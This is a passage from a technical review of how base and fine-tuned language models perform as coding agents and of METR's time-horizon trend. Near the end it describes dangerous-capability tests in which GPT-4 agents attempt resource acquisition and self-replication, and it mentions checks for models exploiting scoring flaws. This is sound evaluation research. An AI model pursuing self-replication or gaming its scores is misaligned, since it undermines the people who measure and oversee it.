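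Other laboratories use similar material in both stages. Su and colleagues used trajectories discarded from post-training datasets. NVIDIA's team kept its best trajectories for fine-tuning and put the rest into midtraining, along with their system instructions and tool definitions. The midtraining trajectories use Nemotron's chat template and include 30 million tool calls from more than ten harnesses. A checkpoint taken after such midtraining has already been trained on most of the conventions that an ordinary harness relies on.

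Training methods also differ in whether the model learns to predict tool outputs, which could matter when a base model is run as text to be continued. NVIDIA's team trained only on the agent's own turns, because including tool outputs lowered the later SWE-bench Verified score from 37.8% to 27.5%. The daVinci-Dev researchers trained on every token, including the outputs. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes doing the same when midtraining a Qwen3-Next model on a large collection of agent runs to teach it how code and tools behave. A model that has learned to predict tool outputs might be more likely to invent them when the harness doesn't stop it in time, but none of these experiments tested that.

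Differences in exposure to agent-style text also help explain why five checkpoints solved nothing in Yu and colleagues' cold-start test. Three of the five were Nemotron models, and NVIDIA's midtraining team reports that the Nemotron pretraining corpus contains almost no agent interactions. This supports the view that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did better because its training data included agent-style text, but it doesn't explain the results of the other two checkpoints, which were DeepSeek models.

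Training on agent data doesn't guarantee a high score. Su and colleagues note that GLM-4.5's developers included synthetic agent trajectories in its midtraining. If the released base checkpoint was taken after that stage, it had an advantage over Qin and colleagues' stage 2 checkpoint, but it solved only 16.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the same harness. The amount of agent data, its quality and its similarity to the test harness probably all matter, and readers can't infer any of them from the label "base".

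## Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before and after tuning

The label "base" covers very different checkpoints, so the gap between base and tuned scores is best studied one model at a time. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the most data, as the only model that Qin et al. and Yu et al. both ran as an agent before and after fine-tuning. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified range from 20.2% to 69.2%.

| Version | Tested by | Harness | Prefix | Sample | Pass@1 |
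|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yu and colleagues | Not given | None | Full set, runs not given | 20.2% |
| Base | Qin and colleagues | SWE-agent with ASAP | None | 100 tasks, 3 runs | 24.0% |
| Base | Qin and colleagues | SWE-agent with ASAP | 3 steps | 500 tasks, 8 runs | 34.23% |
| Base | Qin and colleagues | OpenHands with ASAP | 3 steps | 500 tasks, 8 runs | 39.23% |
| Fine-tuned on 70,000 examples | Qin and colleagues | SWE-agent | Not given | 500 tasks, 3 runs | 37.47% |
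| Released model | Qin and colleagues | SWE-agent, original | None | Full set, runs not given | 49.40% |
| Fine-tuned on 16.8 billion tokens | Yu and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Full set, runs not given | 61.2% |
| Released model | Public score | Not given | Not given | Full set, runs not given | 69.2% |

### Which scores are comparable

The released model's two scores differ by 19.8 points, even though they come from the same weights. The harness, step limit and sampling settings could all contribute. This difference is larger than the 15.2 points between the base model with a prefix and the released model in SWE-agent. The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by 49.0 points, but much of that could come from how each laboratory ran its test.

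Comparisons within one laboratory are safer.

| Comparison | Gap in points | What differs besides training |
|---|---|---|
| Base with prefix (34.23%) and light fine-tuning (37.47%) | 3.2 | ASAP's hints, and perhaps the prefix |
| Base without prefix (24.0%) and light fine-tuning (37.47%) | 13.5 | ASAP's hints, and 100 tasks instead of 500 |
| Base with prefix (34.23%) and released model (49.40%) | 15.2 | Text format, hints and prefix |
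| Base without prefix (24.0%) and released model (49.40%) | 25.4 | Text format, hints, and 100 tasks instead of 500 |
| Light fine-tuning (37.47%) and released model (49.40%) | 11.9 | Perhaps the prefix |
| NVIDIA's cold start (20.2%) and NVIDIA's fine-tuning (61.2%) | 41.0 | Unknown, because the cold-start settings are missing |

None of these pairs isolates the effect of training. Qin and colleagues call their comparison with the released model descriptive because the two versions ran under different protocols. They also don't report whether the fine-tuned model received a prefix. Light fine-tuning added about 3 points if the model had one, but the fairer figure is about 13 if it didn't. The 100 tasks in the test without a prefix seem representative, since the base model scored 33.0% on them with a prefix and 34.23% on the full set.

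The best-matched pair is probably the lightly fine-tuned model and the released one, though neither is a base model. Both ran in SWE-agent on the full benchmark. The released model scored 11.9 points higher, which gives an estimate of how much more Qwen's own post-training achieved than light fine-tuning.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can make the base model look better than the fine-tuned one. The base model scores 39.23% in OpenHands and the fine-tuned model scores 37.47% in SWE-agent, but fine-tuning is unlikely to have made the model a worse agent.

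### No single correction factor

The light fine-tuning experiment suggests that a laboratory cannot forecast a model's score after tuning by multiplying its ASAP score by a fixed factor. Qin and colleagues trained four base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran each fine-tuned model three times on all 500 tasks.

| Model | Base pass@1 | Fine-tuned pass@1 | Gain in points | Ratio | Base pass@8 | Fine-tuned pass@3 |
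|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 3.2 | 1.09 | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 2.8 | 1.13 | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12.2 | 2.66 | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 11.6 | 2.63 | 23.0% | 31.6% |

Applying Gemma's ratio to the larger Qwen3.5 model gives a score of 90%, but that model reached 37.47%. Applying the Qwen model's ratio to Gemma gives less than 8%, but Gemma reached 18.70%. Adding a fixed number of points works no better, because the gains range from 2.8 to 12.2 points.

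The two weaker models may have gained more because ASAP drew out less of their ability. If the Qwen3.5 models had already learned from pretraining how agent runs usually go, they had less to learn from the examples. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment can't confirm it.

Full post-training produces larger and even more uneven changes. As base models in SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were 3.5 points apart. Their released versions scored 74.00% and 49.40%, 24.6 points apart. MiMo-V2.5's score nearly doubled, while Qwen's rose by less than half. Gemma had the lowest ASAP score of the six base models in SWE-agent, but Yu and colleagues list its released version at 52.0%, 7.3 times its base score. The 52.0% figure may come from a different harness.

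After the same fine-tuning by NVIDIA, Nemotron-Nano went from 0% at a cold start to 28.5%, Nemotron-Super from 0% to 53.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 20.2% to 61.2%. These improvements can't be compared as ratios because two of the models started at zero. The gains of 28.5, 53.1 and 41.0 points don't measure added skill either, because the zeros may partly reflect the interface rather than the models' skill.

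The order of the models was more stable than their scores. Qin and colleagues found the same ranking before and after light fine-tuning, which gives a rank correlation of 1. With four models, a random ordering would match one time in 24. But three of the four are Qwen models, and the bottom two are almost tied, 0.26 points apart before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. If the researchers had taken the base scores from OpenHands, those two would have swapped places and the correlation would have been 0.8. They present the result only as a consistency check. The result supports roughly dividing the models into one strong, one middling and two weak.

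### What the released models do differently

The execution logs give some idea of what post-training changed. The figures below are percentages on SWE-bench Verified, using ASAP for the base models and the original SWE-agent for the released ones.

| Behavior | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Released | MiMo-V2.5, base | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a valid edit to the source | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
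| Runs tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Makes a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submits explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ends with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Changes exactly the files in the official fix | 44.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 72.1 |

Both base models already did most of what a coding agent does. Qwen's base model edited the source in 70% of runs and ran tests in 86%. But after a failed test, it made another valid edit less than a third of the time, compared with nearly two thirds for the released model. The difference was similar for MiMo-V2.5.

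The large rise in explicit submissions matters less for the score, because the harness collected and graded patches even when the model didn't submit. Qwen's base model solved 34.23% of its attempts but submitted in only 20.57%, so at least 13.7% of its runs must have fixed the bug without submitting. Failing to submit would matter more to a user who needed to know when the work was finished.

The score depends on how many runs produce a patch and how many of those patches pass. For Qwen, the share of non-empty patches that passed rose from 44.2% in the base model to 56.8% in the released model. If the released model's non-empty patches had passed at the base model's rate, it would have scored 38.5%, 4.2 points above the base model. Most of its 15.2-point gain therefore depended on better patches. For MiMo-V2.5, the same calculation gives 56.8%, so fewer empty patches could account for 19.1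 points of its 36.3-point gain. This is probably an overestimate, since the unpatched tasks were likely harder.

A model that reads a failed test and tries again will submit more correct patches even if its first attempts are no better, so higher patch accuracy isn't necessarily a sign of deeper knowledge of code. The protocols could also have contributed. ASAP stops a run after 30 steps, but Qin and colleagues don't state the limit for the released models. A higher limit would allow more repairs after failed tests, and more submissions, even if the model's skill were the same.

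### Evidence that the ability was already there

With eight attempts per task in SWE-agent, Qwen's base model solved 56.20% of the benchmark at least once, or 281 tasks. The released model's score of 49.40% corresponds to 247 tasks. Post-training might therefore have taught the model to consistently solve tasks it could already solve occasionally. Checking this would require knowing how many of the 247 tasks are also among the 281, which the researchers do not report.

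A similar pattern in mathematics started much of the current debate. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

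The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. In one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct answers more likely without teaching new kinds of reasoning.

Lucky guesses can't easily explain the result. The researchers read the base model's work on 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They also gave the base models no worked examples, so many outputs were badly formatted, which should have lowered their scores. Guessing is even less of a concern in software repair, where a patch has to pass the repository's tests.

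*Coverage* gives this idea an exact form. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a reference $\pi$ that does the task well:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=P_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $x$ is a task and $y$ is a response drawn from the reference. The formula gives the probability that the model is at least $N$ times less likely than the reference to produce $y$. Lower values are better. If the reference produces a particular repair 10% of the time and the base model produces it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the repair counts as missing at $N=8$ but as covered at $N=200$.

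Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their experiments use a graph-reasoning task, not agents. In one, a model's average prediction loss kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse, so a better next-token predictor isn't always a better starting point.

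The theory also assumes that the training data covers the task. A checkpoint trained on almost no agent runs may not meet that condition, even if it is good at Python.

Coverage depends on the number of attempts, which makes it hard to define what a model can "already" do. Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts, even random tokens would form a correct answer, so a claim about hidden ability is meaningful only with a stated number of attempts. Eight attempts are few compared with the 128 to 1,024 that they regard as realistic.

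More attempts would probably have helped Qwen's base model. In one test, Yu and colleagues gave it a large head start by starting it just before the decisive step of another model's run. It solved 52.0% of 98 tasks within 8 attempts, 57.2% within 16 and 63.3% within 32.

### Evidence that tuning added ability

MiMo-V2.5's improvement is harder to explain by reliability alone. The base model solved 297 tasks (59.4%) in at least one of eight attempts, while the released version scored 74.00%, equivalent to 370 tasks. The released version therefore solved at least 73 tasks that the base model failed in all eight attempts.

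The weaker models showed the same thing after much lighter fine-tuning. After training on 70,000 examples, Gemma solved 31.6% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 23.0% within eight attempts under ASAP beforehand. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 31.8% and 24.2%. Both models therefore solved some tasks that they hadn't solved under ASAP, in addition to any gains in consistency.

With more attempts, both base models might still have matched their fine-tuned versions. Each doubling from two to eight attempts added between 5 and 6 points to their scores. If that rate continued, they would need between 16 and 32 attempts to match what their fine-tuned versions scored with three. This extrapolation is less encouraging for MiMo-V2.5 because its gains shrank with each doubling, from 8.8 to 7.3 to 5.6 points. It is unclear whether it would reach 74% after a hundred attempts.

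A larger experiment could test this directly by running MiMo-V2.5's base model 128 times on each of 100 tasks. That would take 12,800 runs, about half as many as Qin and colleagues have already made in their main SWE-agent test. If the base model eventually solved nearly everything the released version could, the reliability explanation would be much stronger. Tasks that only the released version solved might reflect ability added by tuning, although the base model might still have failed some of them because of the format.

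Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, does more than improve reliability. It raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts, and the distilled model could solve problems that its base model could not. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's recorded runs is more like distillation than reinforcement learning, so their main result, which is about reinforcement learning, is a poor guide to the effects of such fine-tuning. A released model usually goes through both kinds of training.

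The amount of training also makes it unlikely that tuning changed only the format. NVIDIA's recipe used 16.8 billion tokens, or 16.8 million per training step. ASAP conveys its format in three steps of text, and Hewitt and colleagues taught a model to answer instructions with about a thousand examples. A model can learn where to put its closing tag from far fewer than billions of tokens. Training on that many could also teach it how to search a repository, which mistakes are common in a library, or what a good repair looks like.

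Training volume is still indirect evidence, since a model can train on billions of tokens of what it already does. The harness, rather than skill added by more data, could account for most of the 23.7-point gap between light fine-tuning and NVIDIA's result, because the released Qwen model's public score and its score in Qin and colleagues' test differ by almost as much.

### Later evidence from agents

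A model answers a mathematics problem in a single generation, while an agent can use what it learns from one action to choose the next. Yue and colleagues suggested that this kind of interaction might let reinforcement learning do more, but their code experiments didn't test it. Those experiments also started from models that had already been tuned, so only their mathematics results concern base models.

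Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion with a small search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained one version of a model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers to 200 HotpotQA questions, and another with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions. They then gave each version 64 attempts at 100 new questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first.

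The original model solved 77 of the questions at least once, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the fine-tuned version solved 73. The gap between the original model and the reinforcement learning version widened with more attempts, the opposite of what happened in mathematics. Both kinds of training helped slightly on questions with two independent searches. On mathematics problems, which neither kind of training covered, the original model and the reinforcement learning version each solved 84, and the fine-tuned version solved 89.

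The gain from reinforcement learning is very small. The tuned model solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 22% of the time. The original model may also have been able to solve some of the five, since a model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

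The contrast between the two training methods is better supported. The reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version didn't, while the fine-tuned version solved only one that the other didn't. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because both versions trained on the same questions. However, they built the worked solutions for fine-tuning from the dataset's annotations, and the model might have learned more from recorded runs of a strong agent.

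In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries. The trained models did better than the untrained ones at every number of attempts shown. To find out why, the researchers put the trained and untrained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in a grid game.

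After a deliberately inserted mistake, the result reversed, and the trained version chose better 67.3% and 65.7% of the time. When both versions continued from the same mistakes, the trained version completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and the untrained version completed 22.9%. This closely resembles the behavior of the released coding models, which more readily edit again after a failed test. Recovery from errors seems to be a large part of what agent training improves.

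Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained version's advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when they allowed fewer turns. Comparing base and tuned models under ASAP's 30-step limit could therefore hide some of the benefit of tuning.

Their analysis of probabilities suggests how the two explanations could both be true. The untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, but complete successful runs were far more probable under the trained model. If a repair takes 20 decisions and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the repair in 0.08% of attempts, so eight attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 95% per decision, it succeeds 36% of the time. Greater reliability at each step can therefore appear as a new ability when measured by pass@8.

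Both studies probably started from tuned models rather than base models. Zhai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, whose name also indicates a tuned release. The studies show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that can already follow a tool format. Nobody has yet reported a comparable experiment that follows a base model through each stage of agent training.

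Researchers disagree about whether tuning extends what a base model can do. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the base model's capability boundaries as "largely unbreached", partly because rewards are sparse and the number of possible actions is vast. A model that learns only from its own attempts gets no useful signal from a task it never solves. This argument is weaker for supervised fine-tuning, because another agent can supply a successful run.

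Much of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's improvement after tuning seems to come from hidden ability that its base model already had. The base model does well with repeated attempts, and light fine-tuning added little to its score with a prefix. The evidence that tuning added new ability is stronger for MiMo-V2.5. For both models, the existing scores are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from hidden ability and how much from added ability.

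### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

All the coding scores in this comparison depend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with known defects. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

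The audit implies that at least 82 problems have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct patch, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. Removing the 82 problems would then multiply every score by 500/418, or about 1.2. The gap between the scores of Qwen's base model with a prefix and its released version would grow from 15.2 to 18.1 points, but their ratio would stay the same. But a faulty test may accept some correct patches and reject others, so the effect could differ between models.

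Prior exposure is a more serious problem for measuring hidden ability. A base model that has memorized a public fix can reproduce it without understanding the bug, and eight attempts give it more chances to do so. That success would count as repair ability the model had before tuning. If tuning then made the model recall the fix more reliably, the improvement would look like better software repair.

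Fine-tuning could also expose the model to the benchmark's fixes for the first time, which would make memorization look like added skill. NVIDIA trained on an internal corpus, so outsiders can't check it for overlap with the benchmark.

Memorization is less likely on DeepSWE because its tasks are original rather than taken from public issues. Starting from the decisive step, Qwen's base model solved 25.0% of 120 DeepSWE tasks within 32 attempts, far below its 63.3% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's tasks are also longer and harder, so the difference doesn't measure memorization. Running the base and released versions in the same harness on tasks written after pretraining would remove most of the memorization problem and provide the matched comparison that the current scores lack.

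## METR's tests of early models as agents

The best-known trend in the abilities of AI agents starts with base models. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The earliest models they included, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had no post-training. If the tests understated what these two models could do as agents, growth since 2019 was slower than the fitted trend.

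### From test scores to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sets. The 97 HCAST tasks are mostly in software and take people between one minute and 30 hours. The seven RE-Bench tasks are machine learning research tasks of eight hours each. The 66 SWAA tasks are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

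The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had each model attempt each task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the formula gives a 50% success rate, so $h$ is the time horizon.

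METR created the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which failed almost all the tasks in the other two sets. The table shows the scores of the four earliest models. The horizons come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original data.

| Model | Version tested | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 40% | 0%, assumed | 0%, assumed | 2.4 seconds |
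| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% | 0% | 36.3 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 0314 | 98% | 23% | 0% | 5.4 minutes |

### Where the zeros came from

GPT-2 never ran as an agent because its context window was too small for METR's harness. Kwa and colleagues instead gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They considered this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero on the same tasks. They also report that leaving out the assumed zeros has a negligible effect on their results.

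METR measured GPT-3's result of zero on a substitute, davinci-002, because OpenAI no longer offered the original model. Davinci-002 is a base model that OpenAI advertises as equivalent. METR ran it in the same harness as GPT-4. The harness lets a model run Python and Bash commands and contains no task-specific prompting.

Kwa and colleagues published a transcript in which davinci-002 failed to use the required command format. The harness had just reminded the model to put each command between tags that name the tool, but davinci-002 answered with several lines in its own format, including `bash > touch test.txt` and `python > import time`, followed by a line that began with `submit`. A person can tell what most of these commands mean, but the harness expected the tags.

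METR didn't adapt the harness to davinci-002, whereas ASAP does adapt the harness to newer base models. Kwa and colleagues also don't report how often the harness could parse the model's commands, so it's unclear how many of the failures on HCAST came from commands it couldn't read.

### How much ability the zeros could hide

The zeros probably don't understate GPT-3's ability by much. For the SWAA tasks, METR used a simple prompt with worked examples, developed on separate practice tasks. A base model can handle such a prompt fairly well, and the tasks involve no tool calls. Even so, davinci-002 failed about a third of these single-step tasks.

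Suppose that a short HCAST task takes ten steps, each as easy as a SWAA task, and that the model has to get all of them right. At 65% per step, it would succeed

$$0.65^{10}\approx 1.3\%$$

of the time. Real HCAST steps are probably harder, because an agent also has to find the relevant information, which the SWAA tasks provide. The same calculation gives 82% for GPT-4, well above its actual 23%. Even with perfectly formatted commands, then, davinci-002 would probably have completed very few of the tasks.

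The tests could have missed more of GPT-3.5's ability. It scored 95% on single steps, close to GPT-4's 98%, but only 1% on HCAST, compared with GPT-4's 23%. Small differences per step can add up over a long task, but GPT-4 may also have scored higher partly because it handled the harness better. One of the original GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002, had already worked as an agent in Yao and colleagues' ReAct tests, with worked examples in its prompt. METR's agent had no such examples for its tasks, and it used a later stand-in, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That model was tuned to follow instructions, so its score doesn't show what a base model could do.

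GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon is also hard to measure because it falls between the longest SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks, where METR had no tasks. The estimate therefore depends on the curve between the two sets, and a harness that lowered the HCAST score would also lower the horizon.

Guessing biases the early scores upward. Some SWAA tasks have four options, so a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of those right. If all of them did, GPT-2's 40% would correspond to knowing only 20% of the answers:

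$$\frac{0.40-0.25}{1-0.25}=0.20$$

The true correction is smaller because some SWAA questions don't offer options. Kwa and colleagues left guessing out of their model and say that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the results. For these two models, then, the bias from guessing at least partly offsets any bias from the harness.

METR also put more work into some later models, spending two to three engineer-weeks each on getting good results from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models received at most minor changes to a shared harness. Because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and feedback, METR gave it a harness that generates six possible commands at each step, has the model score them and runs the best one. GPT-3 also struggled with tools but had to use the standard harness. This unequal effort makes growth look faster than it was.

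### What higher early scores would do to the trend

A calculation with just the first and last models gives a good idea of the size of the effect. Over a period of $D$ days in which the horizon grows from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the doubling time is

$$\frac{D}{\log_2(h_1/h_0)}.$$

GPT-2 was released in February 2019 and o3 in April 2025, so $D$ is 2,253 days. Kwa and colleagues give o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Growth from GPT-2's 2.4 seconds to 110 minutes takes 11.4 doublings, or one every 197 days. This is close to the 207 days Kwa and colleagues got by fitting a line through all the leading models.

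| GPT-2's true horizon | Doublings up to o3 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 seconds, as measured | 11.4 | 197 days |
| 4.8 seconds | 10.4 | 216 days |
| 9.6 seconds | 9.4 | 239 days |

If GPT-2's true horizon was twice METR's estimate, the doubling time would be about 10% longer. If it was four times the estimate, the doubling time would be about 21% longer, but GPT-2 would also be ahead of GPT-3's measured 8.9 seconds, so that measurement would have to be too low as well. Even the larger correction stays roughly within the 95% confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues give for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days. An error in GPT-3.5's horizon would matter less because its release date is nearer the middle of the period.

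For forecasts that extend this trend for years, a change in the doubling time matters more than an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1's horizon of 39 minutes. Starting from there and doubling every 218 days, the horizon would reach a month of work in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

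### Doubling times with and without the early models

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test set to 228 tasks and moved the tests to new software, but METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again. Among its reasons for leaving models out, METR mentions that these three would have required significant changes to the tool-calling harness. The updated long-run trend therefore still uses their 2025 scores.

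| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with the old scores for the three early models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 is much faster than the long-run trend, but underestimated base models can't explain the difference. Raising their scores would make the long-run trend even slower and leave the trend since 2023 unchanged. If METR did underestimate GPT-2 and GPT-3, progress has sped up by more than the table shows.

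GPT-2's measured horizon also isn't low compared with an extrapolation from later growth. If horizons had doubled every 165 days before GPT-4 as well, GPT-2's would have been about 0.6 seconds, a quarter of the 2.4 seconds METR measured. This suggests METR didn't underestimate GPT-2's horizon, but only if the growth rate was constant. If growth accelerated, GPT-2's true horizon could be well above 2.4 seconds and still fit the data.

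Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. Lower results for early models and higher results for recent ones make growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR did not retest three of the models, so the updated long-run trend combines results from two different tests, and nobody knows how the new set would have changed those three scores.

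The harness affects even tuned models. When METR moved the original tasks to the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher in the old setup, and METR concludes that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness or its prompts. The differences almost disappeared on the revised tasks.

Some of the doubling times in the table are also slightly too short because of a statistical error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the original method included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. When METR corrected the error in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR's explanation doesn't include a new doubling time, but if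 Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time between the two would rise by about 5%, from 131 days to about 138. Growth would still be much faster than the long-run trend.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth may also have been faster since 2024 because of reinforcement learning that trains models to carry out long sequences of actions. They think this training could keep progress fast, but the gain could also be a one-time result of easy improvements.

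This explanation changes what "underestimated" means for GPT-3. A better harness would show what its original weights could do in 2020. Modern agent training might have made the same model much more capable, but nobody gave it that training at the time. The time-horizon trend therefore combines progress in pretraining and post-training. It's a reasonable way to track the agents people can use, but it can't show how quickly their base models improved.

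The evidence for acceleration is still limited. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025. When they excluded the SWAA tasks and all models from before 2023, they got a doubling time of 172 days, which is within the margin of error of the 207 days for the whole period.

### Early GPT-4 agents and the limits of their tests

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its first published agent tests appeared in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023). Kinniment and colleagues built four agents and tested them on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves to other computers and adapting to new obstacles. They published the results with a warning about post-training.

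| Agent | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Reduced |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Full |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4-early, a version from before the release | Full |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | Full |

The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training did not target the abilities tested, and they warned that better harnesses could also help. They thought the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers ran further tests during pretraining.

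METR's tests provide weak evidence that fine-tuning improves a model's abilities as an agent. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks in a pilot set than GPT-4-early did. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, not specifically to act as an agent. Kinniment and colleagues call the result only a possible example of fine-tuning improving the relevant abilities.

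OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses GPT-4-early to show the model's risks with minimal safety measures, but describes it as "fine-tuned for instruction following". The comparison is therefore between two tuned models, and it can't show how GPT-4's base model would have done as an agent. It also can't isolate the effect of the extra tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds details of the training method and data, so outsiders can't check what else changed between the versions.

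ARC had worked under tighter restrictions when it tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the release. According to OpenAI, ARC had access to several early versions but could not fine-tune them, and it did not have the version OpenAI deployed. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. The system card also excludes custom fine-tuning from its scope. ARC's results therefore left out the last round of OpenAI's tuning and anything users might add later.

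### Allowing for later gains

In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin to test results to account for such gains. The margin should cover improvements that the developer may make before the next round of tests, as well as those that malicious or reckless outsiders may make, particularly if they steal the weights. To estimate how large the gains might be, METR ran preliminary experiments with agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These included measuring the effect of OpenAI's own post-training over time.

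A margin based on tuned models may be too small for a base checkpoint. Tuned models have already learned to use tools, so much of their further improvement comes from better prompts, better harnesses or more of the same training. A base checkpoint could make all of those gains and also stop issuing unreadable commands that make it fail tasks. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the gains from light fine-tuning also varied too much between base models for one margin to suit every checkpoint.

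Developers' reported test results have also depended on the post-training available at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a score of 19% on SWE-bench "using the best available post-training and public scaffolds at the time". Including these conditions is more useful than giving the score alone, because readers can tell that later post-training or a better harness might raise it. The same document reports that GPT-4o completed none of OpenAI's autonomous replication and adaptation tasks in 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps. This result is little evidence of how the same weights would perform after training for this kind of work.

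METR now adapts its harness more systematically than it did for GPT-3. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses among several harnesses and fixes what it calls "spurious failures". It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards it checks whether the model exploited flaws in the scoring and whether it had enough tokens to finish.

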